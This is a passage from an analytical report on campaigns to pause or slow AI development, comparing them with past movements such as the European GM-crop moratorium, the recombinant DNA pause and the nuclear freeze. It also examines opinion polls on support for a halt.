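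Partners also have to answer for each other's conduct. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. A nurses' union considering a joint event would want to know what its partners say about violence and how quickly they act when someone seems to encourage it. In an earlier case, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, quickly parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. He had been hired a little over two weeks before. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

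Members of the coalition would find it hardest to agree on what to accept. "Slow down" could mean a cap on training runs, a halt to data centers or, as one musician on the London march suggested, licenses for legitimate uses of AI. If British ministers offered a moratorium on data centers in exchange for the coalition dropping its demand for a cap on training, Global Action Plan, which supported the march, would get what it asked for, but PauseAI would gain very little. The groups would need to decide beforehand whether any of them could accept such an offer alone, and whether those whose demands were met would keep campaigning for the remaining ones.

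Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will become an "omnicause", and he expects extinction to be the concern that it drops. He also worries that popular demands, such as data-center moratoriums, often make poor policy, and he thinks safety advocates could lose their credibility as experts. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the constituencies that organize will shape the laws.

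Seismic's poll gives each of them some support, because it found that extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. A campaign on such a weak issue needs allies, but those allies would lose few supporters by abandoning the issue. PauseAI would therefore do better to get a limit on training into the joint demand at the start, while its partners still need its volunteers, than to hope they will add one after winning their own demands.

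## What earlier movements achieved and whether the comparisons hold

Campaigners against AI cite past moratoriums and treaties that worked, while their opponents cite the Luddites and the decline of nuclear power. Most of these comparisons hold up better for some kinds of demand than for others.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Supporters of AI protests favor the example of the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops because small groups beat a rich industry within a few years, without a GM disaster to point to. When the first American GM crops reached Europe in 1996, the industry looked much stronger than its critics. Sales of GM seed grew from roughly $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto, the American market leader, spent $5 million on one European advertising campaign in 1998.

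Public opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Two unrelated events probably contributed. In March 1996 British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, which made official assurances about food hard to believe. In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep.

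Campaigners then put pressure on the companies that sold food. Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets at supermarkets, the British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large retailers and manufacturers followed within about a year. The companies gave up very little, because GM ingredients offered shoppers no noticeable benefit and non-GM ones were easy to buy. Other activists destroyed trial crops, often at night, which forced researchers to pay for security. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to run trials in a market that was closing.

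Governments turned this pressure into policy through national vetoes. *Decision on EU biotech strengthens WTO rules based system*, a chronology from the pro-biotechnology Global Farmer Network, records nine EU approvals between 1994 and 1998. In February 1997 Austria used a safeguard clause to ban a type of maize that the EU had approved, and the EU let the ban stand. USTR, the US government's trade office, lists Luxembourg, France, Italy, Greece and Germany as also having used the clause. Green parties sat in several of these governments. In June 1999 five governments, enough to block new approvals, announced that they would do so until the EU tightened its rules.

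No law created this moratorium, so people date it differently. Approvals stopped in October 1998. A World Trade Organization panel that heard complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina put the halt between June 1999 and August 2003, but the second date is only when the panel was set up. Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* (2006) described the complaint as covering 1998 to 2004, and GMWatch's *Monsanto scientist helped author GM guide*, from an anti-GM campaign site, reports that the EU approved a Syngenta sweetcorn in May 2004. According to WTO (2006), the EU had categorically denied that any moratorium existed. The panel found undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, and found that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. By then the European Commission had said that the ruling would not influence its decisions.

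The effect on European farming has lasted more than 25 years. Farmers in the EU may grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize called MON810. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, expected Spain to plant almost 70,000 hectares of it in 2025, about 95% of the EU total, with Portugal growing the rest. AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* puts the worldwide GM area that year at a record 216 million hectares, so the EU's share is around 0.03%. China's GM area grew by 79% in the same year. The campaign slowed the technology in Europe but had no visible effect on its worldwide spread.

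Europeans also kept using GM crops. Spanish farmers feed their livestock on imported GM soybeans, and the European Commission keeps approving such imports (*Commission authorises and renews use of four safe genetically modified crops*, 2025). The changes were mainly in where farmers grow the crops and what appears on food labels. Guerrero notes that Spanish food manufacturers removed GM ingredients mainly to avoid labeling them.

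The restrictions are now loosening slightly. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes a law that splits plants made with newer gene-editing methods into two categories. Plants with a few changes that could also have come from ordinary breeding will count as conventional. The rest stay under the old GM rules, and national governments may still ban growing them, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. The rules apply two years after the law enters into force.

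Most plant scientists think the approved GM crops were safe. If they are right, the case is an awkward precedent for AI campaigners, because it suggests that a movement can win a halt whether or not the danger is real.

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is a fairly good guide to what campaigns against data centers can achieve. Local and national governments can refuse permission without a treaty, and people in a place that blocks data centers can still use models that run elsewhere, much as Spanish farms feed their pigs GM soy from Brazil. The campaign is a poor guide to what campaigns for a halt to frontier training can achieve. Monsanto had to sell its seed to European farmers, so closing that market left it no reason to offer the seed there, but a California laboratory can train its next model without any European customers. Military competition also gives governments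 a reason to continue frontier training that they did not have for growing GM crops.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

GM crops grew out of a technique that biologists had once voluntarily stopped using. The Future of Life Institute cited that pause in 2023 to show that scientists can agree on limits. In 2017 it had held its own AI conference at Asilomar, the Californian center where the biologists met.

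By 1973 researchers could splice DNA from one species into another, and some worried about what they might create. In July 1974 eleven prominent scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The scientists urged caution with a third kind and did not ask for limits on other biological research. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium.

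In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume. Experiments that looked riskier would need stronger safety measures, and a few would stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines based on this agreement in June 1976, then relaxed them from 1979 as no evidence of harm appeared.

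The recombinant DNA moratorium was a small burden. It covered a few experiments and lasted seven months, ending with a meeting that everyone knew was coming. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, and in the United States the NIH paid for much of it and could withhold grants. Researchers who stopped could study something else in the meantime. No company had investors waiting for a product, and Genentech, the first big biotechnology firm, wasn't founded until 1976. Most importantly, the people who asked for the halt were the ones who would have to stop. In 2023 FLI asked for a pause of about the same length, but the heads of the leading AI laboratories didn't sign.

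Some critics thought the scientists had kept control of the rules for themselves. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, evidently agreed. In 1976 it suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of ordinary residents to review them. After several months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. Pull the Plug could reasonably cite Cambridge as a precedent for its citizens' assemblies.

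A voluntary halt among scientists who publish their results works partly because colleagues would notice a violation, and that protection disappears when the work is secret. Soviet scientists came to Asilomar, and the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors. In those same years, the Soviet government was secretly expanding a huge biological weapons program, which later used genetic engineering.

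### The nuclear freeze

AI campaigners often borrow from the diplomacy that limited nuclear weapons. PauseAI's proposed agency is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Barnett cites the START treaties. The anti-nuclear protest movement of the early 1980s is a harder test of the comparison, because it made roughly the same demand as Stop the AI Race, that each side stop if the other does.

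Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, wrote the nuclear freeze movement's founding document in 1980. She wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to check that the other had stopped. The campaign won wide public support. More than 150 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze in March 1982, and around a million people marched in New York that June. Voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that put it on the ballot that year, and polls regularly found about 70% of Americans in favor.

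The campaign still failed to win a freeze. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but amendments had weakened it and it was not binding. Later that month the House released money for the MX, a new intercontinental missile, with help from members who had just voted for the freeze. The Senate rejected the resolution in October. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Many voters apparently wanted a freeze but cared more about other issues.

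The nuclear freeze movement may have influenced what came later. Reagan opened new arms talks in 1982 and began to sound more conciliatory in 1984. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty to scrap all their intermediate-range land-based missiles, which went further than a freeze on those weapons would have. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives peace movements much of the credit. Others credit Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, after the freeze campaign had faded. Both explanations fit the dates, so the treaty is weak evidence that mass protest leads to agreements, though it makes it hard to call the movement useless.

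A nuclear freeze was in some ways easier to arrange than a pause on AI. Only two governments had to agree, satellites could count missile silos, and each side already had more warheads than it could use. Consumers also didn't have to give up a product they enjoyed. A pause on AI would be easier in one respect, because chips and data centers belong to companies that governments can regulate, whereas a freeze required governments to restrain their own armed forces.

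### Killer robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is the only one of these movements that concerns AI directly. A coalition of charities and rights groups launched it in April 2013 to win a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. FLI supported the same cause with an open letter in 2015 and a 2018 pledge signed by more than 200 technology companies and 3,000 individuals.

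The campaign against autonomous weapons has won broad support, but not from the countries that build them. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A 2018 Ipsos poll in 26 countries found that 61% of adults opposed them. By 2023 more than 70 states wanted new international law, and over 30 of those wanted a binding prohibition. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross asked for a treaty by the end of 2026, but when talks resumed that year campaigners were still arguing for the basic principle of human control.

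The convention works by consensus, so any large military power can block a treaty. Russia, Israel, South Korea, the United States and Britain have all opposed a pre-emptive ban. Meanwhile the weapons have become more useful. In the war in Ukraine, both armies have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after losing contact with their operators.

The same convention did produce one of PauseAI's favorite examples of success, the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. States negotiated that ban before any army depended on such lasers, and it left them free to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. The forum and the consensus rule were the same, so the outcomes probably differed because of how much the major powers wanted each weapon.

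Campaigners could seek a treaty without the powers that object, as the movement against landmines did in 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined the mine-ban treaty, though the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 five members near Russia, including Finland and Poland, gave notice that they were leaving because the military threat had grown and they might need mines.

If the main powers wanted a ban on superintelligence, compliance would be easier to check than under a ban on autonomous weapons. A small workshop can put targeting software on a cheap drone, while training a frontier model still takes thousands of specialized chips. But the record of the campaign against autonomous weapons so far suggests that these powers will resist giving up a technology they expect to fight with, however the General Assembly votes.

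### Abstinence and zero-Covid

Opponents of a halt and critics who prefer engagement also draw comparisons. Moore and Ogbunu's essay in Undark compares refusing AI with abstinence-only sex education, which they call ineffective or even counterproductive. They mention research but don't describe it.

The best single test is an evaluation of four abstinence programs in Virginia, Florida, Wisconsin and Mississippi, which Mathematica Policy Research carried out for the US government and published in 2007. The researchers randomly assigned children, most of them aged 11 or 12, either to a program or to a control group that got only the usual local services. Four to six years later they surveyed 2,057 of them. In both groups, 49% had never had sex, and the rest had started at an average age of 14.9. Those who had had sex also reported similar numbers of partners in the two groups.

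The programs also didn't make unprotected sex more likely. So this evaluation supports Moore and Ogbunu's claim that the approach is ineffective, but not their suggestion that it may be counterproductive.

The result suggests that lectures won't stop students from using chatbots. It is much less relevant to refusers who bargain or campaigners who want a ban. The abstinence programs could only try to persuade teenagers, who don't need a supplier to have sex. But a union contract binds the employer, and a limit on training runs binds a handful of companies, whether or not their customers have changed their minds.

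Zero-Covid, the other comparison in Undark, did involve compulsion. Governments such as China's tried to eliminate the virus with lockdowns and travel limits. Moore and Ogbunu blame these measures for damage to education and mental health and for a political backlash. They think a "Zero AI" approach would be just as naive.

That is a fair objection to banning use. A virus spreads through ordinary contact, so the policy had to control what everyone did, and one missed case could start a new outbreak. But a ban on producing more powerful models would not interfere with most people's lives. A closer precedent is the US government's pause, from October 2014 to December 2017, on funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It affected only a small number of laboratories.

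The zero-Covid comparison would fit better if someone had already released a dangerous model, because enforcers would then have to watch a very large number of people, as the Chinese authorities did.

Whether zero-Covid worked also depends on the country. New Zealand, with about five million people, had recorded only around 50 Covid deaths by the end of 2021, when most adults had been vaccinated and it was giving up elimination. China kept its policy until December 2022, then dropped it suddenly while many older people still lacked a booster. Outside estimates put the deaths that followed at more than a million. Both governments had delayed the spread of the virus, but New Zealand made better use of the delay. The value of an AI pause would likewise depend on what researchers and legislators managed to do before it ended.

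### The Luddites

After Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers in December 2025, a Washington Post editorial said a national ban would "make the Luddites look good", Nichols reports in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*. He replied that he was not a Luddite. Nichols thinks Sanders had no reason to be ashamed of the name.

The original Luddites were English textile workers in Nottinghamshire, Lancashire and Yorkshire. During a depression that had already cut their wages, they petitioned Parliament and their employers for better pay and some protection. When that failed, they broke machines, mostly at night and in disguise, from 1811 to 1816. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812. The government paid informers, transported some of the men to Australia and eventually stationed 12,000 troops in the textile districts. In January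 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

On the modern reading, the Luddites objected to how factory owners used machines, not to the machines themselves. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) describes them as skilled workers who feared losing control of their livelihoods to a few owners backed by the state. The history mostly supports this. Nottinghamshire knitters had worked on mechanical frames for generations, and they often smashed the frames of employers who cut wages or made shoddy goods while sparing those of neighboring employers. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", and some employers did raise wages for a while.

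People who use "Luddite" as an insult are wrong about the workers' motives, but the workers did lose, which people who proudly call themselves Luddites sometimes forget. By the historian E. P. Thompson's figures, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. Of the 3,378 men who had trimmed cloth by hand, 1,170 were then out of work.

The Luddites lost under conditions that no longer apply in democracies. Few of them could vote, and unions were illegal until 1824. Hollywood's writers could vote and unionize in 2023, and they won roughly the kind of control the Luddites had wanted through a legal strike. The comparison is therefore useful for fights over how employers deploy AI, but it is little help with a pause on frontier training, because the Luddites were trying to govern machines that already existed, not to prevent the invention of better ones.

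### Nuclear power

Defenders of the AI industry prefer the comparison with nuclear power, which they see as a good technology that fear destroyed. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, writes that oil companies spent years spreading fear of reactors, and that the resulting shortage of reactors caused millions of early deaths from air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* blames bureaucrats. It repeats a claim that regulation raised the cost of nuclear power ninefold, and warns that data-center moratoriums could do the same to AI.

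Ng gives no source for his death toll, but the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, so having fewer of them probably did lead to more deaths. Opponents have closed or blocked plants. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening the reactor they had just built at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and shut their last plants within three years. Germany closed its last three in April 2023.

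In the United States, the timing doesn't fit well with the idea that activists stopped reactor construction. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and orders had stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high and construction costs kept rising. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labor, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase.

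Costs also stayed high when politicians supported nuclear power. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got their license in 2012 and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the original estimate. The effects of regulation and protest are hard to separate completely, because protesters demanded some of the rules and used hearings to delay construction. But activists seem to have hurt the industry most where the economics were already poor or where an accident had just happened.

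France provides similar evidence. A large crowd marched against a reactor at Creys-Malville in 1977, and one protester died, but the government still built the most nuclear-dependent electricity system in the world. The French state wanted energy independence and controlled the utility, and opponents had few ways to block its nuclear plans.

If AI resembles nuclear power, campaigners should expect to gain most when investors are already nervous. They can't rely on that nervousness now, while companies are still competing to spend more on data centers. Ng's worry also applies more to some AI campaigns than others. A broad moratorium could delay useful medical or scientific work, and its supporters ought to count that against it. A limit on the largest training runs would leave existing models in use, so it would give up only future benefits.

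### What favors restraint

Five conditions recur in the cases where restraint worked. The table applies them to the four campaigns that sought a halt, and to frontier AI at the end of 2026. The ratings are judgements, and some are arguable.

| Condition | GM crops in Europe | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear freeze | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
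| Weak military value | Yes | It seemed so | No | No | No |
| Visible accidents | No, but a food scare | No | No | Few | Some |
| Available substitutes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| National control | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Result | Lasting halt to most cultivation | Seven-month halt, then rules | No freeze | No treaty so far | Undecided |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that the successful campaigns targeted technologies with little military value. Having few producers is clearly not enough, since the freeze met that condition and still wasn't easy. Accidents can help, as Chernobyl did in Italy, but two of these campaigns won without one. National control helps a great deal, though countries can succeed without it when the other conditions hold. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on CFCs, which PauseAI cites, is the best example. A few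 chemical companies made most CFCs, substitutes were on the way, no army depended on them, and British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer two years earlier.

A table like this is easy to bias, even by accident, because whoever fills it in already knows which campaigns won. It also covers only movements that people still talk about, leaving out hundreds of petitions that failed and were forgotten. PauseAI picks treaties that worked, Ng picks a technology he thinks was worth having, and Moore and Ogbunu pick policies that their readers probably already dislike. Studies that sample protests systematically avoid some of this bias, but they rarely include anything as large as a ban on a technology.

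Comparisons are more convincing when the cases have more in common. Countries banned blinding lasers under a UN convention but have not agreed to ban autonomous weapons under the same convention. American farmers planted the same GM seeds that European governments kept out. Europeans who refused GM food accepted insulin made by genetically modified bacteria, because patients could see the benefit. These comparisons suggest that military value, national vetoes and visible benefits each matter, but they cannot show how much.

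On the number of producers, AI does well today, though Barnett's figures on efficiency suggest that this advantage will shrink each year.

The comparisons are weakest on military value. Governments already want AI for intelligence, targeting and cyberattacks, and many of their advisers think the leading country will dominate the others. Winning over the public won't change that, so campaigners would have to persuade governments of Grace's point that the AI itself may win the race.

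Accidents have started to happen, but they haven't yet had the effect of Chernobyl. The Hugging Face breach frightened experts and executives, but it killed nobody and most people never noticed it. The GM case suggests that the trigger might instead be something only loosely connected to the danger, such as a scandal that makes people stop believing official assurances, and no campaign can plan for that.

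Whether a more powerful AI model has a substitute depends on what people want it for. Someone who wants help with a letter can use last year's model, so they would lose nothing if more powerful ones were banned. An investor who has paid for a data center in the hope of automating most office work has no substitute for the model that would do it. Campaigners would probably meet less resistance from users than from investors and governments.

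The demands differ most in whether one country can meet them alone. A state legislature or a planning committee can stop a data center, as European governments stopped GM maize. The US government could impose a temporary halt on its own, because so many of the leading laboratories and chip designers are American, but it would need a president who wanted one and an answer to the worry about China. A lasting ban on superintelligence would need several rival powers to agree and keep checking on each other, so that demand looks much more like a nuclear freeze or a ban on autonomous weapons than a ban on GM crops.

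## What opinion surveys show about support for a halt

Polls find that majorities worry about the speed of AI, but far fewer polls ask whether it should be stopped than whether it is moving too fast. Majority support would not guarantee a halt, since it did not bring about a nuclear freeze in the 1980s.

### The pace of AI

The best independent baseline is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute in Chicago, asked nearly the same question from 24 to 28 September, after the Hugging Face breach and the executives' calls for a slowdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports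 that 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

The incidents of the summer don't seem to have changed opinion on this question much. The comparison is rough, because Pew's total includes the 16% who weren't sure. Without them, Pew's figure rises to 75%, and worry appears to have fallen by September. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports a poll of 1,005 registered voters from 23 to 26 January, whose answers were closer to AP-NORC's. In that poll, 6 in 10 thought AI use was moving too fast, 3 in 10 thought the pace was right and 6% thought it was too slow. A rise of about four points since then could easily be sampling error.

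The longer trend depends on which old poll we start from. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast in 2023, which suggests that worry has grown. But Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* covered a YouGov poll from the same year, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Comparing that 72% with the 64% of September 2026 would wrongly suggest that worry has fallen.

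Pew Research Center's series is more reliable because it has used one fixed question since 2021, asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the "more concerned" share at 52% in late June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults has continued to rise.

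People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. Pointer (2026) wrote in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that 70% of people under 30 "think the technology should be slowed", but AP-NORC had only asked them how fast it was developing. Some of them may want safety tests or help for workers, and others may have no policy in mind.

CBS News and YouGov came closer to asking about a halt when they surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down, but very few want to stop it completely. Most think the United States has to develop AI faster than China, and that AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. These people might still support a pause on training, which would leave today's AI in use, but probably not a campaign to stop AI altogether.

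### Superintelligence and an immediate pause

FLI commissioned the most detailed poll on stopping the most advanced AI from the firm Bryson Gillette, which interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. FLI released the results with its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. In the headline result, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30% who said "never" and 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first.

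A company that passed a convincing safety test would satisfy the second of those two groups but not the first. About three in ten therefore supported a permanent ban. FLI's statement would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public agreed to it, which is closer to what the second group wants.

The same respondents were less cautious about "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled people across many jobs. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% said nobody should ever develop it and 40% wanted proof of safety first. Separately, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

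Sponsored polls like this one need checking against independent ones, because the sponsor chooses the questions, the accompanying explanations and the numbers in the press release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone as opposed except the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. But the full report, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 16% favored development either at full speed or through normal business processes, and another 16% were ambiguous. A fairer summary would have been that people opposed the current course by about four to one.

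The questionnaire was more balanced than the slogan. Respondents read that superhuman AI was controversial, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. They also read that many AI researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks, which might have frightened some. Few seem to have believed this, since few thought the step would be quick.

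Independent polls support the general direction of FLI's findings. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But Pew, AP-NORC and CBS News asked broader questions, so their results can't confirm that 30% want a permanent ban or that 64% want an immediate pause. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported a similar result in 2023, but it came from another poll for the AI Policy Institute. FLI has encouraged independent researchers to do more such surveys.

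Sponsors with other priorities get milder results. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally friendly to technology, reports that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39% more harmful. The difference could arise without either sponsor doing anything improper, because asking whether AI will be helpful brings different things to mind than asking whether it might escape control.

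### How the question changes the answer

The table compares four questions. The polls used different samples at different times, so wording is only one reason why the results differ.

| Poll | What people chose between or judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly |
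| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 83% yes, 8% no |

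Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a poll of 1,001 registered voters in which most chose the "careful" option, despite a mention of China. That option is hard to reject because few people want to be careless. Fox News didn't ask whether respondents would accept China pulling ahead, and the CBS News poll suggests that many would not. The question "Should the United States pause even if China carries on?" would test this much better.

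"Until it is proven safe" also sets no time limit. People who agree with it could be supporting anything from a short delay, if they expect proof within a year, to a ban, if they think proof is impossible.

FLI's respondents accepted reasons both for and against developing expert-level AI. Curing diseases was a good reason to develop it according to 83%, and 60% said the same of competing with other countries, but 61% thought mass unemployment was a good reason not to. Campaigners and lobbyists could therefore each cite a majority from the survey. Respondents judged each reason separately, so the survey doesn't show how they would weigh curing diseases against losing jobs.

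Another problem is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes. People do this to be polite, to finish sooner or because they have no firm opinion. It inflates support for any proposal that a poll presents alone, so it can inflate support for both a proposal and its opposite. Pollsters can reduce it by making people choose between two proposals, or measure it by giving half the sample the reverse statement.

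In its poll, FLI asked separately about several approaches to advanced AI. 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both, though one continues development and the other stops it. Those answers can be consistent, because someone could want a pause now and slow development later, or find either acceptable. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both. That overlap is harder to explain in the same way.

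In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Both statements could easily be true, so agreeing with both isn't necessarily a sign of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

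### Data centers

Pollsters have also asked about data centers, a more concrete subject. Between 29 May and 1 June 2026, The Economist and YouGov explained to Americans what data centers are, then asked about building them in their own communities. YouGov (2026) reports that 60% were opposed and 24% in favor. Opposition was 64% among Democrats, 63% among independents and 52% among Republicans.

In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, about two-thirds of respondents opposed new data centers anywhere in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A legislator who blocks a data center is therefore doing what most voters say they want. But people can oppose data centers because of noise, water use or electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence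 of whether they want AI development to stop.

### Who is more cautious

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Some of this gap may reflect who is in office. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 74% in 2026, under Donald Trump. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. CBS News found that views on AI didn't closely follow party or age, so the size of the party gap seems to depend on the question.

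The evidence on age is mixed too. In September, 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those 60 and over told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. But in a January Fox News poll, voters aged 65 and over were more likely to say so than those under 30. The Fox question was about the use of AI, and younger voters more often said that AI had helped them personally. A poll of 1,000 people might also include only 150 under 30, giving that group a margin of error of about eight points. The rise in concern among young people is better established. Gallup (2026) also found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen most sharply among them.

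Frequent users of AI tend to be less cautious about it, but people who know more about it do not. When FLI's pollster tested respondents on what current systems can do, 72% of high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. Daily users, self-described experts and low scorers were more open than average to unrestricted development. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), based on a non-random online survey of 5,154 adults in July, offers a possible explanation. Using AI appeared to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

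Americans are also unusually worried about AI compared with people in other countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. A treaty would need support in countries whose people are much less worried. Britain may be closer to the United States. In January 2025, a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% of Britons would outlaw AI smarter than humans, though this is another sponsored result.

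Surveys rarely ask AI researchers and the public the same question about a halt. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did, but only about AI that could have feelings or other experiences. The public tended to agree that governments should discourage its development, averaging 0.30 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), while the researchers tended to disagree, averaging −0.53. Both groups leaned against governments encouraging it. The researchers may feel differently about superintelligence.

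The study also found that the public leaned slightly towards saying developers should never build such systems (0.20), but was roughly neutral on whether governments should ban them (−0.13). Campaigners therefore can't assume that everyone who thinks a company shouldn't build something also wants a law against it.

### Support and salience

People can support a pause without basing their vote on it. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 hardly anyone named AI or technology. None of the 2026 results above ranks AI against prices, health care or immigration, so it is unclear whether AI became a higher priority that year.

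People seem to feel more strongly about AI than they used to. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, 17% of Americans called AI extremely bad for society, while 2% called it extremely good. But people who feel strongly about AI may still care more about other issues, such as rent.

Extinction still ranks low among people's worries about AI. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear and 33% that humans would go extinct. A third is a large share for such an extreme outcome, but a candidate looking for votes would have more reason to talk about jobs, especially as worry about them has grown quickly. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% the previous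 April.

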